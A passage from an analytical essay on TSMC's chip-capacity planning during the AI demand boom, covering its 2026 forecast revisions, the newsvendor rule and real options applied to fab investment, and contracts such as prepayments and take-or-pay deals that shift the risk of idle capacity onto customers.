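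TSMC also changes its schedules. It brought forward production at its second Arizona fab, and Wei said in April that it was getting equipment delivered earlier where suppliers could manage it. TSMC budgets 10 to 20 percent of capex for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Wei explained in July that the range was wide because TSMC moves money between stages of production to buy whatever is holding up output at the time. Testing machines had become one such bottleneck. Packaging capacity was so short that it was limiting customers' growth, and Wei said he welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because chips packaged by Intel could still start as TSMC wafers.

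These measures appear to have had a large effect. N3 brought in 28 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and 33 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafers made up about the same share of revenue in both quarters, N3 sales grew by roughly 60 percent in nine months, before any of the newly planned N3 fabs had opened. Higher prices probably explain some of that growth. By the same calculation, N5 sales grew by about 10 percent, so conversion had not yet reduced them, at least in dollars.

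But TSMC can convert an N5 machine only once, and N5's customers still need wafers. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target, but in April Wei announced that it was planning three more N3 fabs, in Tainan, Arizona and Japan, for production in 2027 and 2028. The extra Tainan fab it announced in October makes four. 张 reported that TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027.

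### Forecasts that kept rising

TSMC raised all its main forecasts during 2026:

| Forecast | First figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth in 2026, in US dollars | close to 30% (January 2026) | above 30% (April), slightly above 40% (July), about 44% (October) |
| Capex in 2026 | $52–56bn (January 2026) | near the top of that range (April), $60–64bn (July and October) |
| Yearly growth in AI-accelerator revenue, 2024 to 2029 | mid-40s percent (2025) | mid-to-high 50s percent (January 2026), "stronger" but no figure (July) |

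TSMC's October forecast of 44 percent growth implies total revenue only 11 percent higher than its January forecast of 30 percent growth did. Revenue in 2025 was $122 billion, so growth of 30 percent would have brought it to about $159 billion and growth of 44 percent to about $176 billion.

In a shortage, a revenue forecast is largely a forecast of the company's own output and prices. In January, TSMC already had more demand for advanced chips than it could meet, so most of the extra $17 billion must have come from making more wafers than it had expected or selling them for more. The sum therefore doesn't measure how far TSMC misjudged demand. Some of the surprise did come from demand, because Huang said in April that TSMC had used more of its overall capacity in the first quarter than it had expected, so some lines with spare capacity must have filled up.

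The midpoint of the capex forecast rose by 15 percent, from $54 billion to $62 billion. In July, Wei attributed the increase to continued growth in demand and higher machine prices. N2 capacity also costs substantially more to build than the same amount of N3 capacity, and A14 will cost still more. TSMC's physical capacity will therefore grow by less than its spending.

In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth but not its forecast for capex, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It may struggle to spend even the unchanged amount. Its capex in the first three quarters was $40.6 billion, so it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth to reach the bottom of its range. The most it had spent in any earlier quarter of the year was $15.7 billion. Huang acknowledged that equipment was in short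 supply but said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance.

TSMC's capex has stayed close to a third of revenue throughout the AI boom: 33 percent in 2024, 34 percent in 2025 and about 35 percent in 2026 if the company meets its forecasts. In 2021, during the pandemic shortage, it was more than half. Higher prices and profit margins account for part of the difference, because they raise revenue without requiring more machines. But the ratio is one reason some observers think TSMC builds too little. An analyst asked about the gap between revenue growth and capex on a call in October 2025, according to a summary by Roadshowing, a website that covers investor events.

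TSMC has been reluctant to give figures for later years. In 2021 it said it would spend $100 billion over three years, but when an analyst asked for a similar figure in July 2026, Huang said only that spending in the next three years would be "even more significantly higher" than in the last three. That commits TSMC to very little, because it spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025 and should spend about 60 percent of that in 2026 alone. The forecasts 张 cites average $75 billion for 2027, with UBS at $90 billion.

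The much larger sums that TSMC announces for the United States are not annual forecasts and have no firm dates. In July it added $100 billion to its plans for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market. In December, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a further $100 billion. TSMC can buy land and apply for permits early, as it has in Arizona, and wait to order the machines, which make up most of a fab's cost. The announcements show how much TSMC is prepared to invest if demand holds up, but much of the money is not yet at risk.

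### What compounding does to a small revision

The forecast for AI accelerators is a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would turn a starting figure into a final one over a given period. Moving it from the mid-40s to the mid-to-high 50s may look like a modest adjustment. The table takes 45 and 57 percent as examples and sets revenue in 2024 at 1:

| Year | Growth of 45% a year | Growth of 57% a year |
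|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2028 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 2029 | 6.4 | 9.5 |

By 2029, the higher growth rate would produce about 50 percent more accelerator revenue than the lower one. TSMC said accelerators made up close to 15 percent of its 2024 revenue, or about $13 billion. From that base, they would bring in about $83 billion in 2029 at the lower rate and $124 billion at the higher one. The difference is equal to a third of TSMC's 2025 revenue.

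"Mid-to-high 50s" could mean growth of 55 percent a year, which multiplies revenue by 8.9 over five years, or 58 percent, which multiplies it by 9.8. The difference is nearly as large as TSMC's entire accelerator revenue in 2024. At 57 percent a year, about 40 percent of the five-year increase comes in 2029 alone. TSMC has to start building most of the fabs needed for that final increase in 2026 and 2027, when it will have seen less than a third of the growth it is planning for.

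In January TSMC also forecast that its total revenue would grow by nearly 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2029, which would roughly triple it. Revenue had already grown by 36 percent in 2025, and TSMC expected growth of about 30 percent in 2026. To average 25 percent over the five years, growth would then have to slow to 20 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, or to 16 percent a year if revenue grew by 44 percent in 2026.

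TSMC may really have expected a slowdown, since Wei said on the same call that he did not know whether the industry could have three, four or five good years in a row. But by July he believed that demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way. The January figures were by then out of date, but when an analyst asked for a new growth rate for AI chips, Wei said it was "stronger and stronger and stronger" and gave no number because it kept increasing.

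### Whether TSMC's forecasts are biased

A forecaster who makes full use of the news should have to revise down about as often as up. Three increases in a row in 2026 suggest that TSMC starts too low, but three revisions during one boom are not much to go on. Each January TSMC forecasts its growth for the year in US dollars, which gives a longer record. The last column compares revenue with the level that the forecast implied, using the middle of each range and counting "slight growth" as 1 percent:

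| Year | January forecast | Result | Revenue compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | mid-teens percent | 24.9% | 9% above |
| 2022 | mid-to-high 20s percent | 33.5% | 5% above |
| 2023 | slight growth | −8.7% | 10% below |
| 2024 | low-to-mid 20s percent | 30.0% | 6% above |
| 2025 | mid-20s percent | 35.9% | 9% above |
| 2026 | close to 30% | about 44% (October forecast) | 11% above |

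TSMC came in above its forecast in five of six years. If it were equally likely to come in high or low each year, it would have about a one in nine chance of beating its forecast at least five times. The record hints that TSMC forecasts low, but it could easily be luck. The years are also not independent of each other, because one AI boom accounts for the last three. In the only year when demand fell, TSMC was too optimistic by about as much as it had been too cautious in the good years. The record is as consistent with TSMC being slow to recognise turns in either direction as with it always guessing low.

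TSMC also has a reason to keep its public forecasts low. Investors punish a company that misses its forecast far more than one that beats it, and Wei told analysts in January that "we used to be conservative". TSMC's forecasts are naturally more accurate later in the year. In October 2025 it expected annual growth of close to 35 percent and capex of $40 billion to $42 billion, according to a summary by the broker Futu (2025), and the results were 35.9 percent and $40.9 billion. Even a proven bias in these forecasts would reveal little about the capacity plan, because TSMC could tell investors to expect 30 percent growth while ordering enough machines for 40 percent.

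TSMC's decisions about fabs are better evidence, and they show that it has both overestimated and underestimated demand. During the pandemic shortage, it planned an N7 fab in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan. When demand for phones and PCs fell in 2022, it dropped the N7 plan early enough to avoid most of the cost, and it later used the site for N2. Its capex in 2022 was $36 billion, below the $40 billion to $44 billion it had forecast in January, partly because it had cut its plans and partly because machines arrived late. Over 2021 to 2023, it spent about $97 billion of the $100 billion it had announced.

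TSMC made the opposite mistake with N3 and planned too little capacity, as the four extra fabs show. It began volume production on the node at the end of 2022, so it must have set its original target before it could have known about the AI boom. An unbiased forecaster could have made the same error. It is harder to explain why TSMC announced the first of the extra fabs only in April 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. Nvidia's previous generation of accelerators used a version of N5, and Rubin is its first on N3. TSMC sees its customers' product plans two to three years ahead, so it should have known by 2024 that Nvidia would move to N3, even if neither company knew how many chips customers would want.

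## How much to build when a shortage and a glut cost different amounts

A foundry with unbiased forecasts would still have to decide how much to build, because its forecast for 2029 is a range of possible demands. Any amount of capacity will be too much for some of them and too little for others. Building for average demand is rarely best, because an idle unit of capacity seldom costs the same as a missing one.

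Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who buys the day's papers in the morning and cannot return the ones left over at night. The economist Francis Edgeworth solved a version of it in 1888 for a bank deciding how much cash to keep for withdrawals. According to *The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008), it arises whenever the amount needed is random, someone has to decide how much to have before finding out, and that person knows what too much and too little would cost. A foundry meets the first two conditions but meets the third only roughly, because it cannot be sure what prices will be when a new fab opens.

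### The newsvendor rule

Suppose a firm has decided to build Q units of capacity and is considering one more. If demand turns out higher than Q, the extra unit saves the firm Cu, the cost of being one unit short. If demand is Q or lower, the extra unit stands idle and the firm loses Co, the cost of one surplus unit. Adding the unit pays as long as

P(demand > Q) × Cu > P(demand ≤ Q) × Co.

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same as

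P(demand ≤ Q) < Cu / (Cu + Co).

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. The firm should add capacity until the chance that demand stays at or below it reaches the critical ratio. If Cu and Co are equal, the ratio is 0.5 and the firm builds for median demand.

A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare applies the rule to a shop that buys Christmas ornaments for $55 and sells them for $80, or for $40 if they are left over in January. A missed sale costs the shop $25 and a leftover costs it $15, so the ratio is 0.625. There is a 45 percent chance that customers want six ornaments or fewer and a 75 percent chance that they want seven or fewer, so the shop should order seven. If it had to throw leftovers away, each would cost $55, the ratio would fall to 0.31 and the shop should order six. A foundry is closer to the second case because it cannot sell last year's unused capacity, though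 it can sometimes convert idle machines to another node.

A hypothetical chip maker pays 100 for each unit of capacity and receives 250 for each unit customers use, so Cu is 150, Co is 100 and the critical ratio is 0.6. Demand will be 120 units (25 percent likely), 250 (45 percent), 400 (20 percent) or 1,500 (10 percent). The table shows what the firm would earn at each level of capacity. Expected profit is the average across the four cases, weighted by probability.

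| Capacity built | Chance that demand is no higher | Expected profit | Profit if demand is 250 | Profit if demand is 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 25% | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| 250 | 70% | 29,375 | 37,500 | 37,500 |
| 400 | 90% | 25,625 | 22,500 | 60,000 |
| 1,500 | 100% | −56,875 | −87,500 | 225,000 |

The firm should build 250 units, the lowest level with at least a 0.6 probability of covering demand. Average demand is 372.5, but building that much would cut expected profit by about 10 percent. Each unit beyond 250 has a 30 percent chance of being needed, so its expected gain is 45 and its expected loss is 70, for a net loss of 25.

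Doubling the top case from 1,500 to 3,000 raises average demand to 522.5 but doesn't change the decision, because the 251st unit is as likely to sell as before. The decision depends on how likely a boom is, not how big it would be. With a ratio of 0.6, the firm would build for the top case only if it thought that case more than 40 percent likely. If that case were 10 percent likely, the ratio would have to be above 0.9, which means each unit in use would have to return more than 1,000.

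A customer using the same probabilities can want far more capacity than the chip maker does. Suppose a cloud company loses 1,000 in profit on every unit it cannot get. Even if it had to pay 100 for each idle unit itself, its ratio would be 0.91 and it would want 1,500 units of capacity, six times what the chip maker plans to build.

With 250 units of capacity, customers are short by 155 units on average, which costs them 155,000. Expanding to 1,500 units would eliminate that cost but reduce the chip maker's expected profit by 86,250. Customers could cover that loss, for example through a prepayment, and still be 68,750 better off. The first 150 extra units are by far the best value, because they cost the chip maker 3,750 and save customers 45,000.

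The numbers are invented, but the gap between what TSMC and its customers stand to lose is real. If TSMC charges $20,000 for an N3 wafer (an assumption, since it does not publish prices), it receives a one-time $1.1 billion for the wafers in a gigawatt of computing capacity. Patel estimates that a gigawatt rents for about $10 billion a year. That rent also has to pay for memory, buildings and electricity, so customers lose less than $10 billion in profit on each missing gigawatt, but they still stand to lose far more each year than TSMC would have earned from the wafers.

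### What the rule leaves out

When all costs are fixed and idle capacity has no other use, the critical ratio equals the profit margin at full output, which is 150 out of 250, or 60 percent, in the example. TSMC's gross margin in 2025 was also 60 percent, so 0.6 is a reasonable starting point for a real foundry. But that average includes old fabs with fully depreciated machines, and it leaves out research costs. A new node has a lower margin at first. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that N3, which went into volume production at the end of 2022, would probably pass TSMC's average margin only in the second half of 2026.

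The example covers a single period, while a fab can run for decades. In the hypothetical $20 billion fab described earlier, a year at full output brings in $7 billion after materials and power, against fixed costs of $4 billion in each of the first five years. Counting only those years, Cu is 3 and Co is 4, which gives a ratio of 0.43, so the owner should build the fab only if customers are at least 57 percent likely to fill it. Over ten years, full output brings in $70 billion against $25 billion for machines, building, staff and upkeep, and the ratio rises to 0.64. TSMC's Wendell Huang told analysts that margins are generally very high once a node is fully depreciated, according to TechSoda.

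A long life also makes it less costly to build too early. If the hypothetical fab stood empty for five years and then ran full for five, it would recover its cost with $10 billion to spare. But the owner would have tied up $20 billion in the meantime. If the owner's capital costs 10 percent a year, the late earnings are worth about $6.6 billion less than the early spending, measured at the time it built the fab.

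Prices also depend on whether there is a shortage or a glut. Suppose the invented chip maker has to cut its prices by 20 percent whenever it has spare capacity. The cut applies to everything it sells, so the expected profit from building 400 falls from 25,625 to 18,500, while the expected profit from building 250 falls only to 27,875. In a shortage, the supplier may be able to charge more for what it does make. Both effects give a dominant supplier a reason to build less than it would under the simple rule.

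A customer that cannot get chips from one supplier may take its future orders to a rival, which makes a shortage more expensive. But if every supplier expands for the same customers, each is more likely to end up with idle fabs.

The rule maximises average profit, so it ignores whether a firm could survive its worst case. Kulkarni (2011), in *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products*, notes that researchers have extended the model to several products and periods, and to managers who dislike risk. These versions have no simple formula, but a computer can solve even large ones fairly easily.

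### Paying for the right to build later

Unlike the newsvendor, who decides once, a chip company can commit in stages. Economists use the term real option for the right, without the obligation, to expand, delay or abandon an investment later. This right is valuable because the company will know more about demand when it has to decide.

The simplest real option is to wait. *An Alternative Method of Long Lead-Time Tool Purchases* (Partlan, 2002), an MIT thesis based on work at Intel, describes why waiting was hard at the time. A lithography machine took nearly 18 months to arrive, about as long as a generation of chips stayed on the market. Intel could have forecast demand much more accurately nine months ahead, but it ordered early and bought more machines than it needed, at nearly $10 million each.

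Partlan also pointed out that some machines were riskier to order than others. Intel would almost certainly use the first ones throughout a product's life, but it might need the last ones only for a short peak in demand. It made sense to order the first group in the normal way and pay for flexibility on the rest.

Intel later used a similar system, which *Capacity Planning in the Semiconductor Industry* (Peng, Erhun and colleagues, 2012) describes. Intel could get equipment through a cheaper, slower option or a faster, more expensive one. It first negotiated prices and delivery times with the supplier, then reserved a total quantity through each option before the planning period began, and placed orders as its demand forecasts changed. Peng and colleagues show that the best ordering policy has no simple pattern even in the most basic case, so they use an approximate method.

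The example of the invented chip maker shows why this can be worth the extra cost. It builds 250 units as before, but also pays 10 a unit for the right to add more capacity at 125 a unit once it knows demand. Each unit it adds therefore costs 135 in total, rather than 100.

| Units of capacity | Chance of use | Average gain per unit if built now | Average gain per unit with an option |
|---|---|---|---|
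| 121 to 250 | 75% | 87.5 | 83.75 |
| 251 to 400 | 30% | −25 | 27.5 |
| 401 to 1,500 | 10% | −75 | 2.5 |

The firm should build the first 250 units outright and buy options on the other 1,250, which raises its expected profit from 29,375 to 36,250. If the top case doubles to 3,000, it should buy another 1,500 options, worth another 3,750. Cheap options therefore give the firm a reason to care how large an unlikely boom might be, which it wouldn't have if it could only build now or never.

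This works only if the later capacity arrives in time. If the delay halved the 250 that each unit returns, the firm would only recover the 125 it spent to add the unit, and the options would be worthless.

Peng and colleagues put the savings from Intel's system at tens of millions of dollars for one manufacturing process. *Optimizing Capital Investment Decisions at Intel Corporation*, a later account from Intel's team, credits the wider programme, which also changed how Intel shipped and installed equipment, with hundreds of millions in savings and at least $2 billion of extra revenue during a global economic crisis. The savings are easier to believe than the revenue, because the revenue figure depends on Intel's estimate of what it would have sold otherwise. According to INFORMS's *2012 Edelman Finalist Intel*, the programme was a finalist for the 2012 Edelman award, a prize for operations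 research, and Intel used the method for later changes of process.

An option fee improves on the free soft orders that Cohen and colleagues studied because it pays the supplier to be ready. But the supplier needs spare capacity to sell such an option at a reasonable price. Intel made its reported gains in a slump. In 2026, chip-making equipment is in short supply, so a supplier that reserves a machine for a customer that may not want it gives up the chance to sell it to somebody else.

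Building the shell of a fab before ordering its machines is another kind of option. If demand disappoints, the owner of the hypothetical fab loses a quarter as much on an empty shell as it would have on a finished fab. If demand is strong, the owner might wait about a year and a half for a finished fab rather than two to three years, going by TSMC's second Arizona fab.

Shells are useful only if the machines can arrive soon after the owner decides to equip them. *Managing Operational Flexibility in Investment Decisions* (Miller and O'Leary, 2005), a field study of Intel, examines the related problem of how delaying or expanding one investment affects others, including some outside the firm. An empty shell gives TSMC flexibility, but ASML and packaging-equipment makers still have to decide whether to build machines for it.

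Abandoning a project can also be a mistake. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, June 2026) reported that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity.

### Thompson's case against TSMC's caution

In January 2026, Ben Thompson argued in his technology newsletter Stratechery that TSMC was building enough capacity for itself but too little for everyone else. *TSMC Risk* cites the latest earnings calls of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, where all four companies reported more demand for AI computing than they could serve. Thompson blamed TSMC's capital spending, which fell in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT came out. In his view, TSMC "didn't buy the hype" when its customers did.

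Ben Thompson expected the same thing to happen again, predicting a "massive shortness in chips in 2029 or so" in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. TSMC had just announced an increase in capital spending for 2026 of 32 percent at the midpoint, less than its 37 percent increase the year before and less than the growth in hyperscalers' spending.

Thompson called TSMC's caution "extremely rational", given what an idle fab costs. But by avoiding that risk, TSMC passes a different one to its customers. If it builds too little, the hyperscalers lose revenue, perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The hyperscalers are slow to react because the loss never appears in their accounts and nobody goes bankrupt from it.

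Thompson argued that asking TSMC to build more would not help, because it had already declined to take that risk. It would build more only if it feared losing business to Samsung or Intel. Competition would also bring the rival's own fabs, in addition to whatever TSMC built in response.

In the newsvendor rule, competition raises Cu. Suppose a customer that cannot get a unit from the invented chip maker also takes its next order elsewhere, and that order would have earned another 150. Cu doubles to 300, the critical ratio rises to 0.75 and the chip maker builds 400 instead of 250, but still not 1,500. The threat of a rival can justify a foundry's preparing for a good year, but building for a 10 percent chance of an enormous boom would require a much higher Cu.

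Intel went through something like this in the 1990s. Until the middle of the decade, according to Partlan, it could tell computer makers what share of their orders it would fill. If they wanted 1.2 million chips and Intel made a million, each had to accept 83 percent of its order. Then AMD and others began to offer alternatives, and Intel lost sales and perhaps customers when a machine was late. The rivals took a small part of the demand, reinvested the profits and slowly built up enough capacity to compete. Partlan's account is background in a thesis on buying equipment, and it gives no figures for how much more Intel built as a result. But it describes both parts of Thompson's mechanism, in which the dominant firm starts to fear shortages and its rivals grow by filling the orders it can't.

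Customers don't create the competition themselves, Thompson argues, because TSMC offers better technology and service, and because moving to another foundry takes years and could ruin a product. Customers also worry that TSMC will punish them while chips are scarce, and each would prefer another company to go first. In the invented example, ten equal customers would each save 15,500 if the chip maker expanded to 1,500 units. No customer would pay the full 86,250 alone, although all ten would gain if they split it.

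TSMC's falling capex is weaker evidence that it doubted AI than Thompson suggests. Its sales fell in 2023, so it had idle machines. Richard Clode, a fund manager, writes in Janus Henderson's *Guardians of the AI galaxy* (2026) that this spare capacity met most of the demand for AI chips in the three years after ChatGPT. That explains why TSMC felt little pressure to spend in 2023, though a fab started that year would have opened just as the spare capacity ran out.

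TSMC might also have thought an AI boom quite possible and still decided not to build for it, in line with the newsvendor rule. Or its planners may have reacted to the latest slump, since people in laboratory versions of the newsvendor problem tend to adjust their orders toward the previous period's demand. The explanation matters because better evidence about AI might persuade a firm that doubts the boom to build more, while a firm that builds little because a glut would cost it too much would need the costs to be divided differently.

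### Shortage or glut

Clode cites the same facts as Thompson but welcomes them. Four companies control the supply of the most important AI chips: TSMC for processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory. He expects them to be the "adults in the room" who stop AI developers' ambitions from causing a glut. In 2000 there were 18 DRAM makers, compared with three large ones now, and any of the 18 could hurt the others by expanding. Janus Henderson cites industry estimates that meeting AI forecasts would require three to five times as much advanced logic and memory capacity. If the industry built that much and the forecasts proved too high, the surplus would be far larger than in 2023.

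Clode also gives a reason to expect a milder glut than the one after 2000. Chip makers were then moving from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so each new fab added more chips than usual. They plan no such change now. Clode invests in chip companies, which earn more when supply is tight, and in his article he doesn't count what their customers lose in a shortage. Thompson, by contrast, sees benefits even in an AI bubble, which would leave the world with much more fab capacity.

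Memory is a useful test of their disagreement because three large firms compete there. Thompson told Collison that if Micron did not build, SK Hynix or Samsung would. He predicted too much memory capacity within a few years. But competition did not prevent a severe memory shortage in 2026. Tim Culpan makes this point in *TSMC to Musk* (2026), published in his Taipei newsletter Culpium, and notes that the critics who blame TSMC for holding back AI have said nothing about memory. He calls the charge against TSMC "untrue and unfair".

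Both views could be right at different times. The cuts that SK Hynix and Micron made in the last slump help explain why competition helped customers so little in 2026. If the memory makers now expand together, the glut Thompson describes may follow. Competition would then increase both the supply of chips and the swings in that supply, and customers who want chips in a particular year cannot rely on it to provide them.

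Culpan defends TSMC partly by pointing to limits on how fast anyone can build. TSMC has to find land, put up buildings, connect utilities and install machines, and it depends on other companies for much of this. Its wafer shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 28.1 percent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth in six years. He argues that growth before then was sluggish more because of limited supply than weak demand. Thompson would presumably reply that those limits reflect what TSMC chose to spend two or three years before.

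### TSMC changes course

Three months after Thompson's article, TSMC announced the three extra N3 fabs. Thompson revised his view in *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp*, published on 20 April. According to Ray Data Co's notes of the same title (2026), he now thought TSMC had gone from sceptical to "bought-in". TSMC's executives usually avoid distinguishing between the uses of their chips, but Wei had spoken in some detail about AI agents.

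In Stratechery's own one-line summary of the same piece, TSMC's leadership is "not truly bought into the AI growth story", which is nearly the opposite. A misprint of "now" as "not" would explain the difference. "Now" fits Ray Data Co's notes much better, since they describe a company breaking its own rules to expand.

TSMC's old practice of capping each node at its target used to suit Nvidia. Nvidia's processors are about as large as a lithography machine can print, so one defect can ruin a whole processor. TSMC can print nine small phone chips on the same area of silicon, and a defect ruins only one of them. Nvidia therefore waited until a node had few defects and took over capacity that TSMC had first built for Apple. Thompson thought Nvidia's Rubin accelerators needed too many wafers for Nvidia to keep waiting for that capacity, and that the new N3 fabs were in effect being built for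 them.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that all the main families of AI accelerators, including Nvidia's, are switching to N3 in 2026, after years in which consumer electronics provided most of the demand for it. One manufacturer's cautious decision about a single node has therefore limited almost every designer of AI chips.

TSMC's later spending increases weaken Thompson's January forecast. The capex range TSMC set in July implies growth of about 52 percent in 2026 at the midpoint, well above the 32 percent he criticised. The increases also weaken his claim that only competition would make TSMC spend more, because TSMC announced the first extra fabs seven months before Intel's chief executive said he had signed an outside customer for Intel's newest technology. Strong demand seems to have been enough to start the change, but the shortage continues.

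Wei has changed his account of how competition affects TSMC's planning. In April an analyst asked him about Terafab, a chip-making project that Elon Musk was planning with Intel's help. Wei answered that TSMC prepares capacity for its customers' demand and "not because of our competitor", Culpium reports. In July he said TSMC considered its competitors whenever it planned capacity, which is closer to what Thompson had predicted. He was speaking to investors both times, and may have been less willing in April to admit that Musk had any influence.

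In April, Wei warned that there were "no shortcuts" in building fabs. Culpan suggests he also wanted to discourage Musk from building any, because extra capacity at a rival would give TSMC's customers more bargaining power in the next slowdown. The warning is still reasonable, since Musk wants to start with 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reach a million, which took TSMC 37 years.

### Intel and Samsung as alternatives

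Intel is the better documented of the two possible rivals. It made chips mostly for itself until recently, and it entered 2026 poorly prepared for a shortage. According to a summary on Stratechery, Thompson wrote that Intel's earnings early in the year were disappointing because it was missing a huge opportunity after selling off capacity.

Customers have since shown more interest. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) reported that those eight companies were evaluating 14A, Intel's next process. But an evaluation commits a customer to very little, and a company negotiating with TSMC has a good reason to publicize one.

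A contract is stronger evidence. On 18 November Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said it had just signed the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process in production. Stan (2026) reports in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* that the unnamed company will use an improved version, 18A-P, which Intel began using for small trial batches in June. Intel did not explain how this deal differs from one in August, when the Japanese chip designer Socionext said it would develop chips on 18A-P. Reports have linked Apple to the process, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal.

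박 (2026), in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, notes that Intel disclosed neither how many wafers the contract covers nor when they will be produced, so it is too early to judge what the contract will add to Intel's revenue. Wei's estimate of how long a customer needs to prepare a design and raise output implies that a company starting from nothing in November 2026 would reach full volume between late 2029 and late 2031. This customer probably started earlier, and Wei has an interest in making the switch sound slow. Even so, the contract is unlikely to do much to ease the shortage before 2028.

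Intel can win customers sooner with packaging, because they can keep buying TSMC's wafers. On the day Tan spoke, Intel and Microsoft announced a separate long-term agreement, and Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for chips of its own design. Morningstar's *TSMC earnings* calls investors' fears on this point overblown, since TSMC is rapidly expanding and improving its own packaging. Intel's packaging could relieve one bottleneck, but it adds no wafers, so it could also make the shortage of TSMC's wafers more obvious.

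Samsung is an experienced foundry and has a large contract, a $16.5 billion order that it announced in July 2025 and that runs until 2033. Musk identified the customer as Tesla. The order averages about $2 billion a year, less than 2 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. Samsung also designs its own processors and phones, so some potential customers would be giving work to a competitor.

Thompson wanted customers to pay whatever it took to make one of these companies a real alternative, and some may be about to try. *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reported in December that some of Intel's foundry customers were considering buying shares in Intel to secure future capacity, and that prepayments were also under discussion. Intel plans to increase its capital spending noticeably, although its chief financial officer said it did not need to raise money.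 A customer that owned part of Intel would share the loss if the new fabs stood idle, and would have a reason to send them work.

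## Contracts and prepayments that move the risk to customers

Prepayments and share purchases, like those Intel's customers were discussing, shift part of the cost of an idle fab to the customer. The supplier can then afford to build more, and the newsvendor rule gives a rough estimate of how much more.

The hypothetical chip maker pays 100 for each unit of capacity and gains 150 on each unit that customers use, so it builds 250 units. If customers promise to pay 70 for each idle unit, an idle unit costs the chip maker 30, so the critical ratio rises to 0.83 and the company builds 400 units. If they promise 90, the ratio rises to 0.94 and the company builds 1,500, enough for a boom that it thinks is 10 percent likely.

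| Customers pay per idle unit | Critical ratio | Capacity built | Chip maker's expected profit | Customers' expected payments | Customers' expected loss from shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 250 | 29,375 | 0 | 155,000 |
| 70 | 0.83 | 400 | 35,250 | 9,625 | 110,000 |
| 90 | 0.94 | 1,500 | 44,600 | 101,475 | 0 |

Both sides do better on average with each step, but the larger guarantee is a gamble for the customers, who avoid paying for unused units only if the boom comes. In the most likely case, they buy 250 units for 62,500 and owe another 112,500 for the 1,250 units they don't use.

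The chip maker also has to consider whether customers would pay what they owed for idle capacity. They are most likely to default in a slump, when the chip maker would be relying on the guarantee. It should build 1,500 units only if it expects to collect at least 93 percent of what they would owe, and otherwise stop at 400. The smaller guarantee justifies building 400 units even if the chip maker expects to collect little more than half.

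### Who loses under each arrangement

Real contracts divide the loss in several ways:

| Arrangement | How it works | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable order | The customer must accept and pay for a set quantity | The customer, if it can pay |
| Deposit or prepayment | The customer pays early and the supplier credits the money against later purchases | The customer, up to the amount it has paid |
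| Take-or-pay contract | The customer pays for a minimum quantity even if it takes less | The customer, up to the minimum |
| Long-term agreement | The two sides fix volumes for several years, sometimes with prices or prepayments | The customer on volume; the supplier on price, if prices can move |
| Customer-funded equipment | The customer pays for machines that the supplier runs | The customer on the machines; the supplier on staff and upkeep |
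| Supplier's investment in the customer | The supplier provides money or guarantees the customer's debts | The supplier |

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chip in 2025 is an example of the first arrangement. The charge covered purchase obligations as well as unsold stock, according to *Primary documents*, a wiki that quotes Nvidia's filings. Nvidia could not sell the chips in China but still had to honour its orders for parts.

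Take-or-pay terms worked for GlobalFoundries, the foundry AMD spun off in 2009. When demand for AMD's PC processors fell in 2012, AMD cut its fourth-quarter wafer purchases from about $500 million to $115 million and agreed to pay a $320 million fee. GlobalFoundries recovered about five-sixths of the lost sales without having to make the wafers. The terms worked because AMD, though struggling, could still pay the fee.

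A deposit gives the supplier its money up front, but the customer may lose that money if the supplier fails. In 2023 the Japanese chip company Renesas agreed to pay a $2 billion deposit to Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide wafers, for ten years of supply. Demand from electric-car makers was weaker than expected, and Wolfspeed went bankrupt in 2025. Renesas lost well over $1 billion. Apple took a similar risk in 2013 when it advanced money to GT Advanced Technologies for furnaces to make sapphire screens. GT never made the sapphire well enough and filed for bankruptcy within a year.

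### Nvidia's firm orders

Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers grew almost eightfold in the year to October 2026, while its quarterly revenue doubled. The commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to company commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) and reached $390 billion by late October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

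The last column below divides the commitments by Nvidia's cost of sales, which is roughly what it spent on making the products it sold that quarter:

| End of quarter | Commitments ($bn) | Quarterly revenue ($bn) | Cost of sales ($bn) | Quarters of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50 | 57 | 15 | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | 119 | 82 | 20 | 5.8 |
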